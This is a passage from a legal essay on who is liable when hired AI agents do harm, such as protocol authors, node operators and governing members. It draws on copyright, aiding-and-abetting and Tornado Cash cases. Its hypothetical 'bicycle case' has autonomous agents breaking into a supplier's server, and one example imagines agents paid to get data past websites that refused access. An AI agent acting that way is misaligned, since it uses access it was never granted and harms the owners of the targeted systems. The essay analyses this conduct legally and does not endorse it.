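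The appeal court in Osaka had applied a rule much like the one in *Grokster*, which would convict a software author only for recommending that people use the program exclusively or mainly for unlawful purposes. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Decision concerning the case in which the accused was prosecuted for accessoryship* (2011) rejected that rule as too narrow but upheld the acquittal by four votes to one. In the majority's view, an author who recommends nothing can still be guilty if they know of and accept either a specific, immediate risk of infringement or a high likelihood that infringement will be too widespread to be called exceptional, and the infringement then takes place.

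The majority thought infringement on Winny was probably that widespread, since by one estimate about 40% of the files on the network were unauthorized copies. But it was not convinced that Kaneko had realized this. He had repeatedly told people not to share illegal files, and his main interest was whether the technology would work. He had also designed Winny 2 so that others could easily identify the internet address of anyone who started a discussion thread, which suggests that hiding users was not his only concern.

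Justice Takehiko Otani dissented. He thought Kaneko had posted the warnings because he foresaw the infringement, and then kept releasing new versions without doing anything to limit it. Otani made a good case that Kaneko knew what was happening. But even he agreed that Kaneko had not wanted piracy to spread, so an American court applying *Grokster* would probably have ruled for Kaneko.

Australian law makes a person liable for "authorizing" someone else's infringement. Ten weeks after *Grokster*, Judge Murray Wilcox of the Federal Court of Australia decided the Kazaa case, *Universal Music Australia Pty Ltd v Sharman License Holdings Ltd* (2005). He found six of the ten defendants liable, including Sharman, the company that controlled Kazaa, and its business partner Altnet. Both had long known that Kazaa's warnings did not work. They could have filtered searches by keyword, but that would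 have reduced their advertising income. Kazaa's website also had a "Join the Revolution" page that attacked the record companies. The page never told anyone to share copyrighted files, but Wilcox thought it would make young users feel that ignoring copyright was "cool".

Schruers and Band (2005), in *Australian Court Finds For Music Company*, found the Australian court's reasoning remarkably similar to that in *Grokster*, given how different the two legal systems are. Wilcox let Kazaa continue if new versions included a keyword filter that users could not switch off and the company pressed existing users to upgrade. He accepted that some infringement would still get through.

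LimeWire, Kazaa and Kaneko all told users not to infringe, but the warnings helped only Kaneko. LimeWire and Kazaa had undermined theirs with advertisements and slogans that encouraged infringement.

### Autonomy, knowledge and published code

Advertising an agent's autonomy is not inducement. Sony's advertisements urged people to "build a library" of recorded programs, and Souter saw no proof of bad purpose in this because building such a library was not necessarily unlawful. An author who promises agents that will work all night without asking permission likewise offers something honest customers want. The promise may be careless if the agents are unreliable, but inducement requires a purpose of promoting the harmful use.

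Knowing that some people will misuse a protocol is not inducement, even if reports of break-ins arrive every week. Courts can blur the line between knowledge and inducement. LimeWire's employees kept news articles in a file labelled "Knowledge of Infringement", and Judge Wood counted the file against the company. A responsible foundation would keep a similar file to learn what was going wrong. If courts treated such records alone as evidence of bad purpose, foundations would have a reason to stop keeping them.

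Publishing code, updating it or giving ordinary technical support does not amount to inducement either. But explaining how to get an agent past a supplier's login page, when a user asks, can. Grokster and Fung both lost partly because they had answered similar questions. Grokster's founder said he often had not read users' emails fully before replying. A foundation that lets an AI agent answer its support email would have a stronger excuse, because a reply that no person read is weak evidence of what the foundation wanted.

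In the bicycle case, an inducement claim against the protocol foundation would fail because the foundation did not encourage anyone to break into anything. The supplier would also have to identify someone else who committed a wrong, which is difficult when no person told the agents to break in.

### Four hard examples for protocol authors

Suppose the foundation had launched its protocol with a post that boasted, "Once these agents are running, nobody can stop them." That would appeal to some lawful users, including businesses whose last software vendor shut down without notice. In the United States, the post alone probably would not establish inducement, because it promotes resilience and doesn't mention break-ins. An Australian judge might give it more weight, as Wilcox did with "Join the Revolution". The audience could also change the answer. If police had just closed a marketplace for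 scam agents, and the foundation posted the boast on a forum for the marketplace's former users, it would be courting those users as StreamCast courted Napster's.

Token rewards could be much stronger evidence. Suppose a network pays the owners of hired agents one token for each completed job, and 2% of the jobs involve a break-in. Rewards rise with harmful traffic, but also with all other traffic. That is weaker than the advertising evidence against LimeWire, where nearly 99% of requests were for copyrighted files. Now suppose the network's developers notice that agents give up when a website refuses them access, and start paying five tokens for any job that gets the data anyway. A court should treat this offer of money for getting past refusals as an active step. The developers might reply that they meant the bonus for agents that wait out a temporary fault or ask the site's owner for permission.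 Their messages from the week they added the bonus would probably show whether that is true.

Default settings that delete logs are harder to judge. An agent's records can contain trade secrets and passwords, so there are good reasons to delete them. Doing so also does not encourage anyone to break in unless the authors advertise that nobody can trace the agents. A court should look for the kind of inconsistency that hurt LimeWire, whose filters protected only its own store. For example, the network might keep every record that helps its authors collect fees and delete every record that would help a victim, even when the two are equally sensitive. The setting would then support other evidence of purpose, but would not be enough alone.

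The maintainer who declines to add a block list has the best defence. Suppose a contributor proposes a list of agents known to have broken into servers, and the maintainer rejects it because rivals would try to get each other listed and banned agents would return under new names. Souter's footnote protects that decision if there is no other evidence. The decision would look worse if the maintainer had added, "Those agents are a third of our traffic." LimeWire avoided serious filtering partly because it expected users to leave for programs that did not filter.

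Even then, the supplier would have to show that the foundation shared the maintainer's purpose. Because open projects have many contributors, the foundation could call the comment a stray remark. LimeWire similarly blamed "rogue moderators" for helping users infringe. Wood rejected the excuse because the company's own conduct over several years showed the same intent. A foundation that disagrees with a maintainer's remark would be wise to say so in the same discussion.

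### Authors who keep quiet

The main objection to the inducement rule is that careful authors can build the same system and avoid liability by not promoting its harmful use. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *LimeWire Smacked Down for Inducing Copyright Infringement*, called LimeWire "a bit of an anachronism" because it dated from 2000 and fitted *Grokster* easily. StreamCast wrote its most damaging messages before the Supreme Court had shown how courts would use them. A protocol author in 2026 has had 21 years of warning, and can launch a network meant for fraud with a post that discusses only compatibility.

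The usual reply is that design and revenue remain evidence even when the advertising doesn't promote the harmful use. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) lists product design, marketing and internal communications as evidence that copyright owners can still use. Courts should also still be able to consider revenue, as Souter did, because *Cox* left inducement liability in place. Groups have difficulty staying silent because people who build something together have to discuss it, and open-source projects often do so in public. An author who works alone but has a coding agent write the software still has to tell it what to build, and those instructions are also evidence. LimeWire's test search for a pop song was revealing even though the company had announced nothing.

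The reply works better against careless groups than against one disciplined author. Souter treated revenue and the lack of filters as support for other evidence, and he did not say that the two together would be enough. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* reads *Cox* as requiring active encouragement through specific acts. So an author who doesn't encourage harmful work or offer a reward for it will probably escape inducement liability in an American copyright case, even if they privately hope for the harm.

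The Japanese test could cover that author, because it depends on how people use the software and what the author knows about that use. But it also threatens authors who want no harm. Kaneko spent more than seven years as a criminal suspect and defendant, although even the judge who would have convicted him agreed that he had not set out to spread piracy. A civil version would be less harsh, since the author would risk money rather than a conviction, but victims would still have to prove what the author knew.

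## Knowledge of harm and the duty to act on it: the node operators

The volunteers who lent their computers to the network in the bicycle case did not advertise anything or encourage anyone, so an inducement claim against them would fail. The supplier has a better argument about what they knew. Their machines ran the model behind the break-in, and the volunteers could have read the incoming prompts but left the machines running.

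### General knowledge, notice and wilful blindness

General knowledge means knowing that some people misuse a network, which every telephone company knows about its own. An operator has notice when somebody tells it which file, account or job is causing the harm. An operator who strongly suspects a wrong and takes steps to avoid finding out is wilfully blind.

The American test for wilful blindness comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, held a U.S. patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had an order for fryers from one of SEB's American competitors. To design them, Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design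 infringed any patents but did not mention the copying, and the lawyer missed SEB's patent.

Eight of the nine justices held that this was enough for a jury to find Pentalpha wilfully blind. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices made this test stricter than recklessness, which requires only knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk. They rejected the lower court's test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the ruling could set the standard for every federal crime that requires knowledge.

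Someone who rents out a graphics card and never looks at the prompts meets neither part of the test, because they have no particular suspicion and not reading strangers' messages is ordinary good manners. An owner who opens the log, sees what looks like a list of stolen passwords, and then sets the log to delete itself every hour has probably met both.

### Napster and the duty to block

Napster argued that it could not tell infringing files from lawful ones, and so did not know of any infringement. The trial judge answered that the law did not require knowledge of specific acts. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit also ruled against the company, but on narrower grounds. It held that an operator who learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it knows of and contributes to the infringement. The court added that an operator is not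 liable merely because its system lets people exchange copyrighted material.

The record companies' trade association had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster said it had cut off the users who offered them, yet the songs were still available. Its executives had downloaded copyrighted songs and promoted the service with screenshots that listed infringing files. Sean Parker, a co-founder, had written of "the need to remain ignorant of users' real names and IP addresses" because they were exchanging pirated music. The trial judge counted that document as evidence of actual knowledge. Under the *Global-Tech* test, it would also be good evidence of wilful blindness.

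The Ninth Circuit limited Napster's contributory liability to cases where it received reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available on its system, and failed to act to stop them spreading. Napster could act because it ran the central index, which the judges treated as part of the "premises" it had to police. Users typed the file names themselves and sometimes misspelled them, but the names had to be roughly right for anyone to find the songs, and Napster could search for them as easily as anyone else. Napster could not comply with the order that followed and had to shut down (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

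The duty to block therefore depended on having both notice of the harm and the means to stop it. Someone who runs a registry of agents and hears that a listed agent sells stolen passwords has both. A home GPU owner has much less of either, because a job may last only a few seconds and there is no list to remove it from.

### Cox and 163,148 notices

Lower courts continued to treat knowledge plus a material contribution as enough for liability, and music companies used that rule against firms that sell internet access. One was Cox Communications, which has about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other copyright owners hired MarkMonitor, whose software detected people sharing their songs and traced each one to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. In 2013 and 2014, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

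Cox sent a subscriber a warning after the second notice. After more notices it suspended the connection until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber telephoned. It considered ending service permanently only after 13 notices. In that period it ended service to 32 subscribers for infringement and to hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to statements by Cox employees who did not want to lose the revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. Both accounts could be true if most subscribers stopped infringing when warned and Cox kept billing the rest.

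A jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 a work. The federal appeals court rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld contributory liability because Cox had continued to serve people it knew were infringing. It ordered a new trial on damages.

On March 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that contributory liability requires intent, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it.

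Thomas thought Cox was clearly not liable under that rule. The company had discouraged infringement by warning and suspending infringers, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it was not enough to make it liable. He cited the 1911 film decision that Souter had used in *Grokster*, this time for its statement that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" does not create liability.

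Taken literally, the ruling ends the contributory duty that the Napster judges had recognized. Ochoa points out that even a company that knows which files are infringing does not induce infringement unless it also takes some step to promote it. Wilful blindness must also lose most of its value in copyright cases, since it served only as a substitute for knowledge. On April 6, the Supreme Court set aside a similar judgment against another access provider, Grande, and sent it back for reconsideration. Lower courts may still resist *Cox*. Ochoa reports that one court has already avoided applying it, on grounds he considers tenuous.

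Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to Thomas's rule. She thought copyright owners should still be able to sue for aiding and abetting, a common-law form of liability for knowingly helping someone commit a wrong. The Court had said in *Grokster* that *Sony* did not displace fault-based rules of that kind. She gave the example of a customer who tells a shop he needs a new internet connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off for years of piracy. Under Thomas's rule, the shop can sell him one without risking liability.

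Sotomayor would have cleared Cox because it knew too little about who was infringing. A notice identified a connection but not the person who had used it, who might be anyone in the household or a neighbor with the wifi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of users of their own. Thomas would have cleared Cox even if it had known who every infringer was.

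Sotomayor has the better reading of the earlier cases. The majority took its two-part list from Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*, which, as Ochoa notes, represented the views of only three justices and did not present the list as complete. Thomas's rule is easier to apply, but Sotomayor's approach would also have protected families from losing their internet access over one member's downloads.

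### Whether anyone still needs the safe harbor

A safe harbor is a statutory defence for intermediaries that meet set conditions. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 created four, for companies that provide connections, make temporary copies to speed up access, host users' material, or offer search tools and links. To qualify for any of them, a company must adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

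All providers except connection providers must also remove or block infringing material when a copyright owner notifies them. A company such as Cox has nothing to take down, because the file is on a subscriber's computer and the transfer is over by the time the notice arrives. Because the Act does not require anyone to monitor users, courts have held that a host loses protection only if it ignores specific infringements it knows about, or specific facts that make them obvious.

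Cox could not use the safe harbor defence because an earlier ruling had found that it had not reasonably carried out its termination policy. Sony argued that the safe harbor would be pointless if access providers faced no liability in the first place. Thomas replied that the DMCA creates defences and does not make anyone liable. Sotomayor thought this made the safe harbor obsolete, and Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that it would no longer have any effect.

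That may be right for companies that only sell access, but Ochoa expects hosts to keep removing files because they can also face direct or vicarious liability, neither of which requires knowledge or intent. The safe harbor protects against both. Damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 a work, so a takedown system is a cheap way to limit the risk. Congress could also restore the incentive for access providers. One option in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) is to make some of the safe harbor's conditions compulsory.

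The safe harbor fits an agent network poorly. Few people who run a node on a home graphics card will have a written policy on repeat infringers, and in a system like BeeNet only the gateway has accounts to close. The safe harbor also covers only copyright, so it is no defence to the bicycle supplier's claim.

### Aiding and abetting outside copyright

For harms such as a break-in, the more important decision is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act. The family said the companies had hosted ISIS's posts and videos, recommended them through their algorithms and done too little to remove them. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that the Act requires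 conscious and culpable participation, and that doing little to prevent misuse does not meet that standard.

The Court took this standard from the common law, which requires an aider to take part in the wrong in order to help it succeed. The platforms had given ISIS no special treatment, and their services were only remotely connected to the shooting.

In 2025 the justices applied the same principles to Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other American gun makers. The makers no doubt knew that some dealers were selling guns unlawfully to people who supplied drug cartels. But Mexico did not identify particular unlawful sales, and the makers sold through distributors they did not control. A plaintiff who makes such a general accusation must show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", and Mexico could not.

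Unlike Thomas's rule in *Cox*, this test lets a court infer intent from knowledge, if the knowledge is specific enough. Sotomayor cited the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from their actions. Someone who hands over a gun knowing the recipient will shoot someone with it can be liable for the shooting, even if they hoped nobody would get hurt.

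The supplier would probably sue under state law, and state courts do not have to follow *Taamneh* when they apply their own common law. Many of them use the Restatement's version of aiding and abetting, under which a defendant is liable if it knew of the wrong and gave substantial help. Copyright law had a similar test until *Cox* ended it. In trademark law, a 1982 Supreme Court decision still makes a manufacturer liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa predicts that defendants will now use *Cox* to attack that rule.

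### Relaying, storing and running a model

What an operator can know about harm, and do about it, depends on what the node does. A relay node passes on messages without using them. The best-known relay network is Tor, which hides who is visiting a website by sending the traffic through several volunteers' computers. The website records the IP address of the last computer, called the exit node, so its owner gets the complaints.

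The owner of an open wifi network has the same problem. In 2010 somebody used the free wifi at Tobias McFadden's business near Munich to share music without permission, and Sony sued McFadden. In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *McFadden* that he owed no damages, because EU law protects a "mere conduit" that does not start a transmission, choose who receives it or change its contents. A national court could still order him to protect the network with a password and require users to identify themselves to get it, but not to monitor all the traffic or shut the connection down.

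Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Tor in its *Dead Island* decision of 2018. The defendant ran open wifi hotspots and Tor exit nodes, and in 2013 someone used his connection to share the video game *Dead Island*. He had already received warnings about other works. Because Germany had changed its law in 2017, the publisher could no longer get a general order against him to stop the infringement. It might still get an order to block access to the game. The statute provides this remedy for wifi, and the court extended it to Tor exits. The defendant also had to pay for the publisher's warning letter, because the older law governed that claim.

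The European approach separates compensation for past harm from the duty to help prevent more, which suits a relay operator well. It would not help the bicycle supplier recover $900,000, but it might help future victims. However, an order to register users would defeat the purpose of Tor and create the same problem for an agent network that promises privacy.

Storage carries more risk. A BitTorrent user is also a node operator, because the program uploads pieces of a film to other people while it downloads the rest. Uploading a film without permission infringes the copyright owner's right to distribute it, so the user is directly liable whether or not they knew it was unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Cox* that copyright owners can and do sue such people. A node operator who chooses to share a pirated set of training data would be directly liable in the same way.

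Some storage networks instead assign encrypted fragments to computers automatically. A computer's owner can then reasonably argue that someone else did the copying, since many American courts require a deliberate act for direct infringement. The owner is more like a host, for whom notice matters a great deal because a stored file stays in place and the owner can delete it.

A node that runs a model fits neither description, because it takes in a prompt and produces new text. Both the DMCA's protection for connections and the EU's for conduits require that the material pass through unchanged, so a GPU owner cannot count on the same treatment as Cox or McFadden. The distinction has some basis, though it seems harsh on GPU owners who understand no more about the job than a relay operator does. The same message could have gone by another route without the relay, but there would have been no plan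 for the break-in if no node had run a model.

### Ordering transactions: the Peraire-Bueno case

On blockchains such as Ethereum, node operators called validators confirm transactions, and whoever arranges the transactions in a block can make money from their sequence. A "sandwich bot", for example, looks for a large pending purchase, buys the same asset first, and sells as soon as the purchase has pushed up the price.

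Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, set a trap for these bots in April 2023. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes how it worked:

1. The brothers placed eight bait transactions, and the bots arranged trades around them.
2. The trades went into a proposed block through MEV-Boost, software that lets validators leave the ordering of transactions to specialist firms. A relay carries the block from those firms to the validator.
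3. The brothers' validator signed a header, a summary of the block, in which two important fields were set to zero.
4. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents of the block.
5. The brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own and took about $25 million in about 12 seconds.

Federal prosecutors charged them with wire fraud, which requires a false statement that matters to the person who receives it. According to DL News, prosecutors argued that the false header and the switch of the bait from a purchase to a sale were both deceptions. The defence replied that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, disputed in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* the theory that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to run it honestly.

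A jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025. On November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges. She wrote that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" because the relay never looked at them. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral", or even whether it broke laws prosecutors had not charged.

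No one disputed that the brothers knew what they were doing, but the case illustrates that knowing about an act creates liability only if the act is a legal wrong. The lack of terms of use helped them. An agent network could close that gap by making node operators promise to follow written rules, and other members could then enforce that promise. The bicycle supplier never joined the network, but it does not need such a promise, because breaking into a server is unlawful whatever the network's rules are.

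### One volunteer and the $900,000

During the break-in, a volunteer's graphics card ran the model for one of the hired agents. The card returned the commands, and the agent's own software sent them to the supplier's server.

Before receiving any notice, the volunteer has a strong defense. They knew at most that some agents misbehave, and that kind of general knowledge was not enough to hold Napster, Cox, Twitter or the gun makers liable. They could have read the prompts, but failing to read them is not a deliberate step to avoid the truth. The supplier could still claim negligence, arguing that a careful person would have checked, but that claim would be hard to win against someone renting out a graphics card for a few cents an hour.

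In this case, no notice could have arrived in time, because nobody knew of the break-in until the ordering system failed. Suppose instead that the agents kept attacking for another day, and that $200,000 of the loss came from that day. The supplier traces the job and emails the job number to the volunteer. The volunteer reads the email, sees that the job is still running, and leaves it running.

A court that borrowed the *Napster* rule could hold the volunteer liable, because the volunteer knew of a specific wrong and could have stopped helping but did not. A court that borrowed the *Cox* rule could not, because the volunteer neither encouraged the break-in nor offered a service made for break-ins. Aiding and abetting is the claim most likely to succeed. The emailed notice identified the job that was doing the damage, whereas Cox's notices identified only a connection that many people might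 share. Even if the claim succeeds, the volunteer should be liable for no more than the $200,000 of harm done after the email.

The volunteer could reasonably reply that the gateway might have passed the job to another machine within seconds, so switching off the card would have changed little. The volunteer could also reply that anybody can send an email. A rival of the bicycle firm could claim that the firm's agents were breaking into something, just to make volunteers drop its jobs. A notice should therefore count only if it identifies a job that is still running and gives the volunteer some way to check the claim. An email saying "your computer took part in a hack last week" does neither. A notice to the gateway would usually do more good, because the gateway can withhold the job from every machine at once.

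If the network encrypts every prompt so that the volunteers running the model cannot read it, a volunteer cannot check a report that a job is harmful, but can still drop the job by its number. Using such a network is not wilful blindness by itself, because the volunteer, unlike Aimster, did not design the encryption.

The answer would change if the volunteer had a choice of settings. Suppose they ran the card for months with readable prompts, received three notices about different break-ins, found all three accurate, and switched to encrypted jobs the same evening. They would believe more break-ins were likely and would have acted to avoid seeing them. The supplier's best evidence would be the time of the switch.

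## Control over the network: protocol authors and governing members

A volunteer could have done no more about the break-in than switch off one graphics card. The people who write and govern a protocol can sometimes do much more, such as changing the software on every machine at once or removing an agent from the list where others look for help. A victim will argue that these people should have used that power. They will often answer that they no longer have it, and some of them gave it up so that they could make this defense.

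### Five powers

Control over a network consists of at least five powers, and a person can hold one without the others:

- *Changing the code.* Someone with an upgrade key, a secret code that authorizes new software, can change how the whole system behaves. The author of an ordinary open-source program can only publish a new version and hope that people install it.
- *Excluding users.* The keeper of a registry can drop an agent from it, and the owner of a gateway can refuse the agent's jobs.
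- *Halting the system.* Some blockchain programs have a pause function for emergencies.
- *Setting fees.* Whoever sets the fees often collects them too, and can raise the price of an activity that does harm.
- *Running the usual entry page.* People with some technical skill can use most blockchain programs directly. Almost everyone else goes through a website, and its owner can turn visitors away.

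Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, split these powers up. Don Willett, a federal appeals judge, described how it works in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). A user deposits, say, 100 ether (the Ethereum blockchain's currency) into a shared pool and receives a secret code. The user later enters the code to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If thousands of people use the pool, outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

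The developers put the pools on Ethereum in 2019 and at first could alter them. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that made at least 20 of the program's smart contracts, including the pools, permanently unchangeable. After that, nobody could halt a pool or keep anyone out of it.

Other parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed, including a registry of relayers, third parties who pay the blockchain's transaction fee on a withdrawal so that users don't expose themselves by sending money to the new address first. People who had locked up Tornado Cash's token, TORN, to vote earned a small fee from most relayer transactions. They could approve new projects and change optional features, but they could not change the pools. The developers also kept running the website. In 2022 they began blocking addresses on the government's sanctions list from using the site, though anyone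 could still reach the pools without it.

### Copyright's test of supervision and profit

In 1963 a federal appeals court in New York extended vicarious liability beyond employers to H. L. Green, a department store chain. Green had let another company run the record counters in 23 of its stores, and that company sold bootleg records. The court held Green liable because it could dismiss the counter staff and took 10% or 12% of the sales, even though nobody proved that it knew about the bootlegs.

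Copyright's test requires that the defendant have both the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it. Neither part requires intent, so *Cox* did not change the test. Napster met both parts because it could search its index and block users, and pirated songs drew people to its service.

A protocol author can escape the supervision requirement for vicarious liability by having no power to intervene. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that Grokster and StreamCast could not supervise their users because they had no means of blocking them. The film companies argued that both firms could change their programs through updates, but the judges considered this irrelevant. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside a year later because of evidence that the firms had induced infringement, and it did not discuss supervision. In the LimeWire case, Judge Wood let a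 vicarious claim go forward on evidence that the company could have filtered files and denied users access. It is therefore unsettled whether the power to send out updates counts as supervision, though an author who cannot send any does not face this risk.

The financial part of vicarious liability depends on how the organization is paid. Cox's flat fee protected it from vicarious liability, and a foundation funded by annual dues is in a similar position. But a network that takes 1% of every job earns money directly from the jobs that go wrong.

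The bicycle supplier would have trouble using this test at all, because outside copyright, American courts mostly limit vicarious liability to relationships such as employment and partnership. They have refused to go as far as they do in copyright even in the closely related field of trademark law. In 1992 an appeals court in Chicago said that the operator of a flea market where traders sold fake Hard Rock Cafe T-shirts would be vicariously liable only if the operator and the traders were partners, could sign contracts on each other's behalf, or jointly controlled the goods. A protocol author meets none of these conditions with respect to a stranger's agent.

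### Code that nobody owns

In August 2022 the U.S. Treasury's sanctions office banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, because the North Korean hacking group Lazarus had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Six users sued. One had donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him.

The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024, Willett and two colleagues on the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. An owner can keep other people out, but after the ceremony nobody could keep anyone out of the pools. Even the sanctions did not stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The Treasury lifted the sanctions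 in March 2025.

The ruling offers protocol authors limited reassurance, because the court interpreted one word in a 1977 statute and did not decide who must pay when code does harm. It also treated the changeable contracts differently because their developers could disconnect them. An author who wants the benefit of the ruling therefore has to give up the ability to fix mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that this conflicts with legislation requiring the contracts of token-governed groups to "be capable of upgrade or amendment". A developer who follows that rule may bring the code back under the Treasury's authority.

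### Two developers, two courts

Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, lived in the Netherlands, where the District Court of Oost-Brabant convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, traces $1.2 billion in laundered ether to 36 thefts.

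Pertsev said he had wanted to protect people's privacy and had no technical means of preventing abuse. The judges replied that Tornado Cash worked the way he and his partners had designed it, and that if he had wanted the power to act against abuse, "he should have built it in". They also relied on what he knew and did afterwards. He belonged to chat groups that discussed the thefts, told victims and investigators that he could do nothing for them, and kept improving the program until his arrest in August 2022.

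Pertsev has appealed. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that opposes such prosecutions, reports in *Can Code Commit a Crime?* that the appeal court had not yet set a hearing date and that supporters hoped for one in 2027. Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that the trial court treated the code as the launderer and then blamed the person who wrote it. She also asks whether somebody must answer "in eternity" for what strangers do with code that nobody can change.

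That question is fair for the pools but less convincing for the years when Pertsev was still adding to the system around them. De Boer compares him to a car maker whose car is used as a getaway vehicle. The comparison would better suit someone who writes a general agent protocol, because most cars and most agents are used for ordinary purposes. Tornado Cash's only function was to break the trail between sender and recipient, and the Dutch judges thought this suited criminals.

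American prosecutors have had less success against another founder, Roman Storm. In August 2023 they charged him with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) describes the broader question as whether developers of decentralized privacy tools can be criminally liable for what others do with them.

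Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about who controlled Tornado Cash. According to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), prosecutors said that the founders had made more than $12 million from a service they knew criminals were using. The defence said that Tornado Cash was software that ran by itself, not a service, and that users kept control of their own money. On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting count and could not agree on the other two. DLA Piper (2024) explains that this count rested on the theory that Tornado Cash had conspired with its relayers, who belonged to the part of the system the developers had not locked. Chainalysis, a firm that helped the government build its case, was one of the relayers in 2022.

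Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him despite the verdict. His lawyers argued that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. Failla heard arguments on April 9, 2026. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the motion was still undecided in late August, when she set the retrial on the two deadlocked counts for April 26, 2027.

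Before the hearing, the defence pointed Failla to *Cox*, which the Supreme Court had just decided. Prosecutors answered that Cox had worked to discourage infringement, whereas Storm's efforts were "window dressing at best". They said he had told victims he had little control over the protocol, although he and his partners made over 250 changes to Tornado Cash's infrastructure in the period covered by the charges. According to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026), the prosecutors added that the founders had discussed feasible ways to reduce crime but not used them.

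The prosecutors' comparison with Cox is not their best point, because although Cox's warnings helped it, Justice Thomas's rule does not require anyone to send warnings. A simpler argument is that *Cox* concerned civil liability for copyright infringement, and criminal statutes have their own tests. The jury applied a section of the money-transmitting law that covers moving money a person knows comes from crime, so knowledge matters even if the person did not encourage the crime.

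The 250 changes are more damaging, but both sides could be right about control. Storm could not alter the pools after 2020, but he and his partners could alter the website and much of what made the pools convenient. If he told a victim that he couldn't help, that would have been true of freezing stolen money in a pool but misleading about turning the next thief away from the website. Prosecutors say, as the newsletter writer Molly White puts it, that he had gone from software developer to service operator.

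The developer's argument does little to help someone who clearly runs a service. In September 2026 another federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service that took custody of customers' coins. Sterlingov had denied running it, but Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

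The Justice Department has also limited its policy on prosecuting developers. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* quotes Matthew Galeotti, a senior official, as saying that developers of "neutral tools" should not be held responsible for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. Galeotti left open the possibility of charges, in limited circumstances, under the section on which the jury convicted Storm. An official can change such a policy at any time, so a careful developer would not rely on it.

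### Scam tokens and the exchange that listed them

Judge Failla also decided *Risley v. Uniswap*, the closest civil case to the bicycle supplier's claim. Uniswap is a set of smart contracts that lets people swap one crypto token for another without a company holding the money during the swap. Anyone can create a token and offer it there. Nessa Risley and other buyers lost money on tokens that turned out to be scams. They did not know who had issued the tokens, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which built the exchange, and its founder, Hayden Adams.

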